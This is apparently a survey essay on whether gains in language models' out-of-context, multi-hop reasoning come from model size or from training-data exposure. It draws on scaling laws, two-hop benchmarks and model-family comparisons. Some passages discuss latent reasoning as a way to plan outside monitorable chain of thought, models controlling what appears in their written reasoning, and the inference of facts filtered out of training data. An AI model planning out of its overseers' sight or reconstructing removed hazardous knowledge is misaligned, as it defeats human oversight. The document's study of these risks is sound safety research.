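# Model size or training data? What drives gains in out-of-context reasoning

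## What out-of-context reasoning is, and why size and data rise together

Out-of-context reasoning is a language model's ability to reach a conclusion from facts it learned in training, when neither the facts nor the reasoning steps appear in the prompt or the answer. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) named this ability. Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Newer models generally show more out-of-context reasoning, but they are also larger and have trained on more text, which mentions each person, place and thing more often and in more wordings. We therefore can't tell from a rising score alone which of these changes produced it.

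### Deduction and induction without written steps

Suppose one document in a model's training text states that Ann's closest friend is Ben, and another, unrelated document states that Ben was born in 1984. Each statement is a single fact, meaning one relation between two things. "When was Ann's closest friend born?" is a two-hop question because answering it requires joining the two facts. Ben, whom the question doesn't mention, is the bridge entity. A model that joins the two facts and replies "1984" straight away has reasoned out of context.

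The same question is much easier in two other settings. In the first, the user pastes both facts into the prompt, so the model only has to combine them. In the second, the user lets the model write out its steps, which researchers call chain of thought. Once the model has written "Ann's closest friend is Ben", it only has to answer a question about a single fact. In both settings, a reader can follow the reasoning in the text.

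In a 2023 talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans illustrated this contrast with a simple logical example. The premises "A implies B" and "A" can both appear in the prompt, or each can appear in a separate training document that the model has to recall. Evans described two points at which the model might combine the recalled premises, both covered by the definition of out-of-context reasoning. The model could recall one premise after the other while it produces the answer, or training could already have combined them, so that the model only needs to recall the conclusion.

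A model can also reach the right answer through a shortcut that skips the reasoning. If Ann's name and the year 1984 often appear near each other in the training text, the model can produce the year without using any fact about Ben. Accuracy on two-hop questions also depends on how many of the single facts the model recalls. If a model faces 100 two-hop questions, answers both underlying single facts correctly for 60 of them, and gets 15 of those 60 two-hop questions right, its composition rate is 25%. This rate is its accuracy on only the two-hop questions for which it answers both single facts correctly. A larger model with the same rate that recalls both facts for 90 of the questions would get 22 or 23 right, so its plain accuracy would be higher even though it combines facts no better.

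Some out-of-context reasoning is inductive, meaning the model has to infer a hidden pattern from many training documents rather than join two stated facts. In 2024 Treutlein, Choi and colleagues studied this form in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of new documents. These gave distances and compass directions between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". Each label stood for a real city, in this case Paris. The model trained on about 5,000 such statements per label, with some noise added to the distances. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the labelled one, so that no nearby city would reveal its location.

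No document named the hidden city. When the researchers asked for it, the model gave the right name 56% of the time on average. It also put 57% probability on the right local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, which requires the extra step of working out the country. The same model essentially failed the in-context version, in which the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt and allowed no written reasoning.

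### Model size and the kinds of data exposure

Model size, or parameter count, is the number of adjustable values in a model. Developers raise it by adding width (larger layers) or depth (more layers). Depth may matter more for two-hop questions, since a model that answers immediately must look up Ben and then Ben's birth year within its layers. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a fraction of the parameters to process any one piece of text. Their developers report a total count and a much smaller active count.

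Training tokens are the total number of word pieces that a model processes in pretraining, including repeats. We can learn little from this total about any one fact in the text, so three further quantities are useful.

Entity frequency is how often the training text mentions a person, place or thing. It is hard to count in natural text, where one woman may appear under her full name, a nickname, a married name and "she". Paraphrase count is the number of differently worded statements of the same fact. The two can differ widely. If 500 web pages contain the same sentence about Ann and nothing else mentions her, her entity frequency is 500 and the paraphrase count of that fact is one.

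Combination exposure means that an entity or fact has appeared in training within a question or statement that joins two facts, such as "Ann's closest friend was born in 1984". A model can learn the single facts without it. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with five wordings of each biography. Single-fact accuracy reached 97%, but accuracy on two-hop questions stayed near zero for people who had never appeared in a joined statement. Below, "data exposure" covers training tokens, entity frequency, paraphrase count and combination exposure.

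### Why developers raise size and text together

Until 2022, developers mostly made their models larger without increasing the amount of training text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) lists five large models of the time, with 137 to 530 billion parameters, most of which were trained on about 300 billion tokens. The largest, Megatron-Turing NLG, was trained on 270 billion tokens, fewer than GPT-3, which was a third of its size.

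Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find which combination gave the best predictions for a fixed amount of computation. They found that when the number of parameters doubles, the number of training tokens should double too. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It used the same amount of computation as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher and beat it on a wide range of tests.

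The best ratio is not always 20 tokens per parameter. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) puts it at around 10 to 12 on two other bodies of text, with no trend as the computing budget grows. The exact value hardly matters here, because any fixed ratio makes model size and token count rise in proportion.

Released models follow the rule only loosely, and most are trained on more text than it recommends. A smaller model is cheaper to run after training, so a developer may prefer to train it for longer. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, the versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters both processed 2 trillion tokens, or about 286 tokens per parameter for the small one and 29 for the large one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported in August 2025 that tokens per active parameter had grown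 3.1-fold a year since 2022 among models with publicly downloadable parameters, and that recent ones were at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

Still, model size and training data usually both increase from one generation to the next. For example, GLM-5, from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, has 744 billion total parameters, up from 355 billion in its predecessor, GLM-4.5, and 40 billion active parameters, up from 32 billion (*GLM-5*, 2026). Training tokens rose from 23 trillion, Epoch AI's figure for GLM-4.5, to 28.5 trillion. Training tokens per total parameter therefore fell from 65 to 38, but tokens per active parameter barely changed, from about 719 to 713.

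More training text also means more exposure to each fact. If an entity appears once per billion tokens, a training run of 20 billion tokens contains about 20 mentions of it, a run of 200 billion about 200, and a run of 2 trillion about 2,000. A statement that joins two particular facts is much rarer. If one occurs per 100 billion tokens, the smallest run will probably contain none, the middle one about two, and the largest about 20. Going from none to a few could matter a good deal if answering two-hop questions depends on having seen the two facts together in training.

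The growth is not strictly proportional. Training on the same documents twice doubles tokens and mentions but adds no new wording. Extra code adds tokens that mention very few people, and the GLM-5 team enlarged its stock of unique code by 28%. The team also used a classifier to select passages rich in world knowledge from medium-quality web text, which could make entity mentions grow faster than the token count.

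### Why a line of models cannot separate the two

Some invented numbers make the difficulty plain. Three models have 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, each with 20 training tokens per parameter, and they score 20, 35 and 50 percent on a two-hop test. Suppose the score follows the rule

score = a + b log N + c log D

where N is the parameter count in billions, D the training tokens in billions, and the logarithm is to base 10. Then b is the number of points that a tenfold larger model gains on unchanged text, and c the number that tenfold more text brings to a model of unchanged size. Because D = 20N, log D equals log N + 1.3, and the rule becomes

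score = (a + 1.3c) + (b + c) log N

The scores rise by 15 points per tenfold step, so b + c = 15, but they don't determine b or c separately. Setting a = 20, b = 15 and c = 0 fits the scores perfectly and attributes the whole gain to size. Setting a = 0.5, b = 0 and c = 15 fits equally well and attributes it all to text. So does b = −5 with c = 20, which implies that making a model larger lowers its score if the amount of text stays fixed. Adding a hundred more models on the same line would give a more precise estimate of b + c, but no more information about how to divide it between size and text.

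The model in the last row of the table is off the line. It has 10 billion parameters and is trained on 2 trillion tokens, or 200 per parameter. This is the only row where the accounts predict different results.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Score if all size | Score if all data | Score if split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 35 | 35 | 35 |
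| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 billion | 2 trillion | 35 | 50 | 42.5 |

The departure has to be large, because if the extra model had processed 25 tokens per parameter, the "all size" and "all data" predictions would differ by about one and a half points, too little to distinguish from the noise in an ordinary test.

The same problem affects the standard formula for how a model's prediction error falls with size and tokens. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, proved that when all models have the same ratio of tokens to parameters, an experimenter can estimate the combined effect of size and tokens but in practice cannot separate the two. Of 24 published sets of training runs, 11 met their threshold for how widely the ratios must vary. Three of the 13 that failed did so because every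 model had the same ratio. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed comfortably. Kricheli and colleagues also trained about 1,900 small models. In 97.3% of comparisons, formulas fitted to runs that varied size and tokens independently predicted the error of new models better than formulas fitted to runs at fixed ratios. Their proofs and experiments concern prediction error, not reasoning, but the problem comes from the choice of models and would affect any score.

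In real comparisons, unlike the invented one, the text changes in quality as well as in amount. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger of DeepSeek's two models, Pro, clearly beats the smaller, Flash, on tests of factual knowledge, and attributes this to parameter count. Three months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a new model with far fewer active parameters than Pro matches Pro's world knowledge, and credits more diverse and better-selected text. The two explanations are compatible, though either comparison alone would give a one-sided answer. Size may limit how much a model retains from a given body of text, and better text may still improve a model of a given size.

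Treutlein and colleagues ran into this problem when studying inductive reasoning. When fine-tuned on the same data, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both models. But they declined to draw a confident conclusion about scale, because the models could also differ in architecture and in how OpenAI fine-tunes them.

### Variation between models and variation between facts

Each model has a single parameter count and a single training token count, so researchers can only detect the effect of either by comparing models. The cleanest comparison uses a model family, which is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trains with the same recipe, ideally on the same text. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of five Romanian-first models, from 160 million to 6 billion parameters, that all processed the same 131 billion tokens in the same order. Tokens per parameter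 fall from 791 in the smallest model to 22 in the largest. Every fact in the text has the same entity frequency, paraphrase count and combination exposure for all five models, so a gap between them cannot come from what the text contained. Researchers can also hold size fixed and vary the number of tokens by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved partway through training.

Entity frequency and paraphrase count also vary between facts in a single model's training data. The same model has processed thousands of mentions of Napoleon and perhaps four of a village mayor. If it combines facts about Napoleon far more reliably, its size cannot be the reason, because it used the same parameters for both sets of questions. Comparing facts within one model is therefore a good way to detect effects of exposure, even in a commercial model whose parameter count is secret.

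Comparing Napoleon with the mayor holds model size fixed but doesn't separate the kinds of exposure. Famous people come with more mentions, more rewordings, more ready-made joined statements and more chances for a shortcut. To separate these, researchers add synthetic (invented) facts to the training data, so they know the exact exposure. In the invented biographies of Karmim and colleagues, every person is described in five wordings, and only one group appears in joined statements. But a hundred thousand tidy biographies resemble the web only distantly.

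### What could be driving the gains

The gains may come from model size itself. A larger model would then have a higher composition rate than a smaller one even on facts with identical exposure in training, perhaps because it has more layers in which to perform two look-ups in a row. The gains may instead come from exposure, in which case a small model would catch up if its training text mentioned the same entities often enough, in enough wordings, or in the right combinations.

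The remaining possibility is an interaction, in which size and data can each partly replace the other. A model of 10 billion parameters might need 1,000 mentions of an entity to reach a composition rate that a model of 100 billion reaches after 100. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes gaps between a small and a large model that close when the small one gets more data from gaps that stay open however much data of the same mixture it processes. Size and data may therefore be partly interchangeable for some facts but not for others. An interaction also cannot be detected from models on a single line, because with D tied to N it shows up only as a bend in the curve, and a bend in the effect of size alone would look the same.

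A developer who wants more or less of this ability needs to know what drives it. If model size does, getting more requires a bigger model, which costs more each time someone uses it. If total text does, longer training is enough. If wordings or joined statements do, a developer could rewrite part of the existing data without changing model size or token count.

Whether size or data drives the gains also matters for safety. Evans argued in the 2023 talk that if out-of-context reasoning works well and improves with model size, models could form plans and build up knowledge without written reasoning that anyone could monitor. They might also work out facts that developers had removed from the training text, such as how to build a weapon. Developers can partly control the ability through the training text if it depends mainly on exposure to particular facts and combinations, but if it comes with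 size, filtering the text offers less protection with each larger model.

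## Test scores of successive released models

The newest comparison is between GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, and the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A researcher wrote 24 questions, most of which require linking several facts in sequence, and asked both models each one at least 20 times. The researcher instructed the models to answer immediately without working anything out, and OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning text for any reply. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 questions and far better on several.

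One question comes in four lengths. In each, the model has to work out which inventor an airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. The shortest version gives the city that the airport serves, and each longer version starts one step further back.

| Starting point of the question | Steps to the answer | Astra | Sol |
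|---|---|---|---|
| The city | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The river on which the city is the furthest-downstream national capital | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| A town on that river | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein, who was born in that town | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Adding Einstein's birthplace to the chain cut Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%. Astra almost certainly knows where Einstein was born, so missing knowledge probably did not cause the drop. The researcher roughly estimated that Astra can follow four or five hops, some of them through fairly rare facts, and Sol two or three.

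The test is small, with 24 questions all chosen by one person. Giving a model the same question fifty times measures how reliably it answers that question, not how well it would answer fifty different ones. The results include no scores for the individual facts.

Early measurements on competition mathematics point the same way. Without writing any steps, Astra solves problems that take people about 30 minutes, while earlier models managed problems that take two or three minutes. A mathematics problem contains most of what the solver needs, so better recall of people and places can't explain much of that gain. The researcher suspected that OpenAI had trained Astra on these problems, but mostly dropped that idea after Astra also did well on the newly invented questions.

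### A test that covers three years of models

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, published a broader comparison in January 2026. It uses natural facts, which models learned in pretraining, because models combine facts taught by fine-tuning much less often.

Each question starts from a simpler one whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, a famous person's age at death, or how many seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. Greenblatt then used that simpler question in place of a number in another question. For example, one two-hop question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Other templates take the number N and ask which state was the Nth to join the union, or who won a particular Nobel Prize or Oscar in the year 1900 + N. Three-hop and four-hop questions add further steps, such as asking for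 the state's motto or the day of the month on which the winner was born.

Every template has many possible answers, so a model that always gives the most common one scores under 5%. The facts in a chain are unrelated, so a model can't easily answer from having seen the first and last entities together. Greenblatt also avoided phrases that work as names. Texts so often pair "17th US president" with Andrew Johnson that a model can treat the phrase as another name for him, which removes one hop from the question. The model had to answer immediately, and a reply that first named a bridge entity counted as wrong.

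| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 60% | 34% |

GPT-4 scored no better than chance on three hops, and Opus 4 scored only a little above it, so nearly all the progress on three hops came with Gemini 3 Pro. Every model scored at or near chance on four hops. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) suggested that the gap between answering with and without written steps might be shrinking with scale. The later scores fit that suggestion, though released models scale up in size and training text together.

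The Gemini figure is less certain than the others. Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the opening of each reply and counted any response that returned reasoning as wrong. Some hidden reasoning could still have gone undetected. Greenblatt estimated a bit under a 10% chance that this greatly inflated the score, partly because the model still failed on four-hop questions. With written reasoning allowed, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of all the questions correctly.

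### Recall and joining

The part that recall plays in a two-hop score can be written as a formula. Let r₁ and r₂ be a model's accuracy on each of the two single facts, and c its composition rate. If we ignore lucky guesses and treat the two recalls as independent, then

two-hop score = r₁ × r₂ × c

If a model always joins the facts it knows (c = 1) and its accuracy on each single fact is 0.6, it scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 on questions that combine two facts. A successor that also has c = 1 but has an accuracy of 0.95 on each fact scores 0.90. The successor's score is 2.5 times as high, although it is no better at joining facts.

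The next table helps check whether better recall alone could explain the rise from 9.7% to 60%. It lists Greenblatt's two-hop scores divided by r₁ × r₂ for three assumed levels of recall, which gives the composition rate each model would need to reach its score.

| Assumed accuracy on each single fact | GPT-4 | Opus 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 48% | 94% |
| 90% | 12% | 38% | 74% |
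| 99% | 10% | 32% | 61% |

At equal recall, the composition rate rises about sixfold from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro. If GPT-4 knew 80% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 99%, the rate would still rise fourfold, from 15% to 61%. For recall to account for the whole gain, GPT-4 would have to know only about 40% of the single facts. That seems too low for atomic numbers and the order in which states joined the union, but this is a guess, because Greenblatt gives single-fact accuracy only for Opus 4.5, which got 99.7%. With recall that high, its two-hop score is almost the same as its composition rate.

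One of Greenblatt's side experiments comes closer to holding recall fixed. In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written steps. His example was adding the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got that sum right in all 128 attempts. On a larger set of such sums, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. Greenblatt then asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, using nearly the same range of facts. Opus 4.5's score fell to 7.3% and Gemini 3 Pro's to 36.0%.

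The two models were about equally good at recalling two facts and adding them, but their scores differed fivefold when they had to use the sum to look up something else. A difference in recall is therefore a poor explanation for Gemini's lead. The experiment doesn't show why Gemini was better at linking the steps, because the models come from different companies and neither has published a parameter count or a training token count.

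Opus 4.5 can follow a chain of facts given in the prompt, but it does badly when the facts are stored in its own parameters. Greenblatt gave it the same kind of question with lookup tables in the prompt, such as a list of every year and its Nobel laureate. With the question repeated several times, it answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones.

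The composition rate also separates recall from joining less cleanly than its formula suggests. Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* sorted facts by whether 13 models had stored them and whether the models could retrieve them. Failures to store a fact became much rarer as models grew, but failures to retrieve a stored fact persisted even in the strongest models. Retrieval was harder when the question's wording or order differed from the training text that contained the fact. In a two-hop question, the model has to look up the second fact from an unwritten bridge entity, which is very different from any wording in its training text. A model may therefore answer the single-fact question but fail to retrieve the same fact in the middle of a chain, which the composition rate would count as a failure to join.

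Neither Greenblatt's test nor the Astra questions come with composition rates for a series of models. The closest results are in an older paper by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, which scored models only on questions whose single facts they knew and left out questions whose first and last entity might have appeared together in training. The best models of the time joined the facts in about 80% of cases when the bridge entity was a country, but in only about 5% when it was a year. Because the rate varies so much with the type of bridge entity, composition rates from different tests can't be compared. Most of Greenblatt's bridge entities are numbers, which are more like years than countries, so the test may be hard for reasons that have little to do with a model's generation.

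### Two results that break the pattern

Opus 4.5 came out half a year after Opus 4 and scored below it on Greenblatt's questions. A newer model has usually processed more recent text and often more of it, so if exposure to training data alone drove the ability, Opus 4.5 should have done at least as well. Opus 4.5 is also cheaper to use, which might mean it is smaller, and we would expect a smaller model to join facts less well if size drives the ability. But a company can also lower a price because it has made the model run more efficiently or because it accepts a smaller margin, and Anthropic has not published the size of either model. Changes in post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, could also have caused the drop. We can say with some confidence only that missing knowledge did not cause it, given the 99.7% score on single facts.

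The other awkward result comes from a subset of the questions that Greenblatt built from better-known facts. It keeps only two templates, which ask for the element with a given atomic number and the state that joined the union in a given position, and drops the questions about seats in state legislatures. Opus 4 scored 31% on the full set and 52% on the subset, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% and 53%.

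The rise for Opus 4 fits the idea that exposure matters, since facts that appear more often in training text should be easier to use in a chain. Gemini's fall is harder to explain this way. Greenblatt's best guess, made with low confidence, is that Gemini 3 Pro knows award winners unusually well, so taking out the award questions removed some of the questions it answers best. If so, facts that are obscure to one model are familiar to another, and a single ranking from well-known to obscure won't fit both.

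But several things changed at once in this comparison. Greenblatt picked the better-known facts by judgement, without counting mentions in any training text. The subset has different templates as well as different facts, and the example questions shown to the model before the test also changed, which may have affected Gemini's score. Opus 4's 21-point rise could come from recalling the single facts better or from combining them better, and there are no single-fact scores for Opus 4 to distinguish the two.

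### What else changes from one model to the next

A two-hop score depends a good deal on the prompt. Greenblatt's main figures come from prompts that add filler tokens after the question, in this case a count from 1 to 300. The filler gives the model no information, but the model runs its layers over every extra token and can use that processing to work on the question.

With filler, Gemini 3 Pro went from 46% to 60% on two hops and from 18% to 34% on three. Opus 4 went from 17% to 31% and from 5% to 7%. Both models gained 14 points on two hops with no change in parameters or training, and repeating the question several times worked about as well. The two-hop gap between them was 29 points with or without filler, but the ratio of Gemini's score to Opus 4's fell from 2.7 to 1.9. Filler helps the most capable models most, so the choice of prompt can also change the slope of a trend that runs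 back to GPT-4.

Changes in architecture are harder to account for. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass their internal state through the same layers more than once before producing the next word. A hypothetical 40-layer model that runs through its layers twice does 80 layers' worth of computation with the parameters of 40. Looping can therefore increase the number of look-ups a model can do in a row without changing its parameter count or training text.

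There is good reason to expect looping to help with two-hop questions in particular. In an ordinary model, the layers that hold Ben's birth year may already have run by the time the model identifies Ben as Ann's closest friend. A second pass gives the model another chance to use them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces failures on two-hop questions to a mismatch between the internal form in which a model learned its facts and the form in which it holds them partway through a chain. A looped architecture aligned the two forms, and the models then joined facts reliably, including in combinations they had not been trained on.

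The researcher who tested Astra came to suspect the loop for much the same reason. OpenAI's explanation is that Astra is a more intelligent model and that looping plays no special role. The researcher found this unsatisfying because some specific mechanism must allow the extra steps. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that looping adds computation in the same way that ordinary layers do, and that moving from a smaller model to a larger one, as from GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-5.6 Sol, would have the same effect. If that is right, looping works like added depth, and a gain from it would support the idea that depth limits two-hop reasoning, even though the parameter count stayed the same.

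Looping was only one of the differences between Sol and Astra. OpenAI says Astra combines changes in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reasoning without written steps improves with some architecture changes and with lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before any post-training. It linked reinforcement learning and model-generated data instead to a greater ability of models to control what appears in their written reasoning. This is some evidence that the gains come mainly from pretraining and architecture.

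Perplexity correlates closely with this ability across releases. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers evidence from several sources that models with lower perplexity reliably do more without written steps, and asks all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. OpenAI has begun to publish its perplexity record, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers. However, the correlation does little to separate the effects of size and data, because perplexity falls when a developer adds parameters, adds text or improves the text. It would become useful for this question if developers also published parameter and token counts.

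### Undisclosed sizes and the trouble with inferring them

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish parameter counts for their leading models. Even if they did, it would be unclear whether to compare total or active parameters, because in a mixture-of-experts model the total can grow much faster than the active part, as it did from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5. If recall depends on the total and the ability to combine facts depends on the layers that process each word, a change like that would improve recall far more than the ability to combine facts.

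Outsiders have tried to estimate the missing sizes from what the models know. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) reasons that each parameter can store only so many bits, so the number of facts a model knows sets a minimum for its number of parameters. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers, from universal knowledge to facts that hardly anyone has written about. According to the project's code page, Pine AI's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)*, accuracy rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count across 93 open-weight models, which range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Size accounts for about 91% of the variation in scores.

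Li fitted this line to open models and used it to estimate the size of closed ones, getting about 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and about 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6. An outside re-analysis disputed the quality of some of the questions and the way Li scored the answers. In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted factual knowledge much better than active parameters did, explaining 79% of the variation compared with 51%.

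Plotting two-hop scores against these estimated sizes would not isolate the effect of size, because the estimates depend on how many rare facts a model recalls, and recall also affects two-hop scores. Suppose two models each have 1 trillion parameters, but one trained on text that mentions obscure people and places ten times as often. That model will answer more of the rare-fact questions, so the probe will overestimate its size, perhaps at 3 trillion. It will also do better on two-hop questions, because it recalls more of the single facts. The plot would show two-hop scores rising with size, although the models differ only in training data.

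The fitted line has the same weakness. Larger open models have generally trained on more text, but estimating a model's size from the line attributes its whole score to size. A probe of factual knowledge would give similar size estimates for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and the later V4.1-Flash, although their active parameter counts differ greatly.

Among the open models in Li's data, however, newer ones recall no more of these obscure facts than older ones of the same size, although developers have been training models of a given size on ever more text. That suggests that recall of very rare facts depends mostly on parameter count, at least over the range of training that open models have had, which makes the estimates more believable as estimates of size. They are still unsuitable here because they rest on the assumption that a closed developer's better text could not raise recall without more parameters,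 which is part of what we are trying to find out.

Estimating a model's size from its price and speed avoids the circularity, because the estimate doesn't depend on what the model knows. Li puts the uncertainty of such estimates at a factor of two or more, since outsiders don't know the hardware or how many requests the company processes together. The estimates might distinguish two models that differ tenfold in size, but they would not settle whether Opus 4.5 is smaller than Opus 4.

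Li's data may be more useful for identifying which releases share a pretrained model. Two models that make the same mistakes about rare facts, such as the same wrong name or date, probably come from the same pretraining run. If models from the same run have different two-hop scores, the pretraining text and parameter count can't be the cause, so the difference must come from what the developer did after pretraining or from how the tester asked the questions.

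## Models of different sizes trained on the same text

Undisclosed sizes aren't a problem with open model families, because their developers publish the parameter counts and sometimes the training text. When models of different sizes are trained on the same text, differences in the text can't explain a gap between them. Comparing checkpoints of a single model shows the effect of training on more tokens at a fixed size.

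The scoring rule from the first section, score = a + b log N + c log D, shows why it helps to train models of different sizes on the same text. Suppose models with 1 and 10 billion parameters both train on 2 trillion tokens and score 30 and 42. D is the same for both, so the whole 12-point difference comes from the b log N term. If the larger model had scored 37 at a checkpoint after 200 billion tokens, N would be the same for both of its scores, and the 5-point gain would come from the c log D term.

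### How closely the families match

OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, according to its 2020 paper. The training data matches even more closely across the sizes of Pythia, a family of research models from the non-profit EleutherAI, because all of them, up to 12 billion parameters, processed about 300 billion tokens in the same order. The LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters each processed 2 trillion tokens.

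The OLMo-2 models from the Allen Institute for AI are less closely matched. In the first stage of pretraining, the models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters processed 4.0, 3.9, 5.0 and 5.0 trillion tokens, so the two largest had about a quarter more than the others. Researchers can correct for this by comparing checkpoints at equal token counts, but differences in training recipe are harder to remove. The 1B model processed about 2 million tokens per parameter update and the two largest about 8 million, so the 1B model received more than three times as many updates as they did.

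OLMo-2's training text is public, so outsiders can count what each checkpoint had processed. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares OLMo-2 models of different sizes. It also compares Crystal and Amber, two models that both have 7 billion parameters but were trained on different kinds of text. Crystal's training mixture was heavy in code, while Amber's was mostly natural language.

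### Do larger models join facts better?

The first well-known result from a model family suggested that larger models are no better at combining facts they know. In 2022, Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models of several sizes two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts. They measured the compositionality gap (100% minus the composition rate), which is how often a model gets the two-hop question wrong when it answers both single facts correctly. Accuracy on single facts rose faster with size than accuracy on two-hop questions, and the gap did not shrink.

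A constant gap can still hide some improvement, because each model's gap is measured on a different set of questions. Suppose a small model knows both facts for 40 questions, mostly about famous people, and joins them for 16. A larger model knows both facts for 80 questions and joins them for 32, so both have a composition rate of 40%. But the larger model may have joined the facts for 24 of the original 40 questions and only 8 of the 40 more obscure ones, which would make it better on the questions that both models know.

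Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for each hop inside the LLaMA-2 models instead of scoring their answers. One of their prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. For the first hop, they converted the model's internal state at each layer into word probabilities to get the probability of the start of Stevie Wonder's name. They then replaced "Superstition" with another song, such as "Thriller", and checked whether the probability fell. In the best layer, it fell 71% of the time for the 7B model, 72% for the 13B and 78% for the 70B, where chance is 50%.

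For the second hop, they nudged the model's internal state in the direction that strengthens "Stevie Wonder" and checked whether its predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The predictions moved closer in 64%, 65% and 61% of cases. The first hop therefore improved with size but the second did not, and Yang and colleagues offered this as a possible reason for the constant gap in GPT-3.

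This test covers only a tenfold range of sizes and examines one route through the model, one layer at a time. A larger model could retrieve the mother's name by a route that the test misses. The test also measures the direction of a change, not whether the model answers correctly.

In later models, the gap shrank with size. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) found that it fell from 74% to 49% between the OLMo-2 models with 1 and 32 billion parameters, and from 72% to 39% between the Llama 3 models with 1 and 405 billion. The composition rate of OLMo-2 therefore rose from 26% to 51%. The 32B model was trained on a quarter more tokens, but that can't plausibly explain the 25-point gain. If it did, then under the scoring rule, tenfold more text would add over 250 points, on a scale that ends at 100.

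The gains diminished as the models grew, and the gap did not shrink between the 70B Llama 3 model and the instruction-tuned 405B model. These results come from four tasks with 100 examples each. Only two involve chaining facts about the world, while the others are translating a word's antonym into Spanish and arithmetic. Khandelwal and Pavlick prompted the models with ten short question-and-answer pairs, while Press and colleagues used full questions, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

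Some of these correct answers may not involve two look-ups. When the Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters translated a word's antonym into Spanish, the antonym appeared inside the model before the Spanish word did. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the researchers found no trace of the director, even when the year was right. The model may have gone straight from film to year. A larger model could also be better at such direct associations, so a rising composition rate would not show whether it was combining facts more often.

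### Which training documents shape an answer

Influence functions are another way to study what changes with model size. They estimate how much a model's probability of a particular response would rise if its training text contained one more copy of a particular document. An influence of 1 means the probability grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Anthropic models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. In one case, they examined a response in which an AI assistant rejected a proposed trade between being helpful and being harmless, warning of "a race to the bottom". For the smallest model, a highly influential document was an online comment about parody and misinformation that happened to contain the same phrase. Its influence was 0.68, enough to nearly double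 the probability of the response. For the 52B model, the most influential document discussed how to design goals for an AI agent and shared few words with the response. Its influence was only 0.13. They also found that influence generally spreads over many documents.

Models of different sizes differed much less on plain facts. Both the smallest and the largest model drew on documents that mention the Consumer Price Index when completing "Inflation is often measured using". A document's influence fell to nearly zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order.

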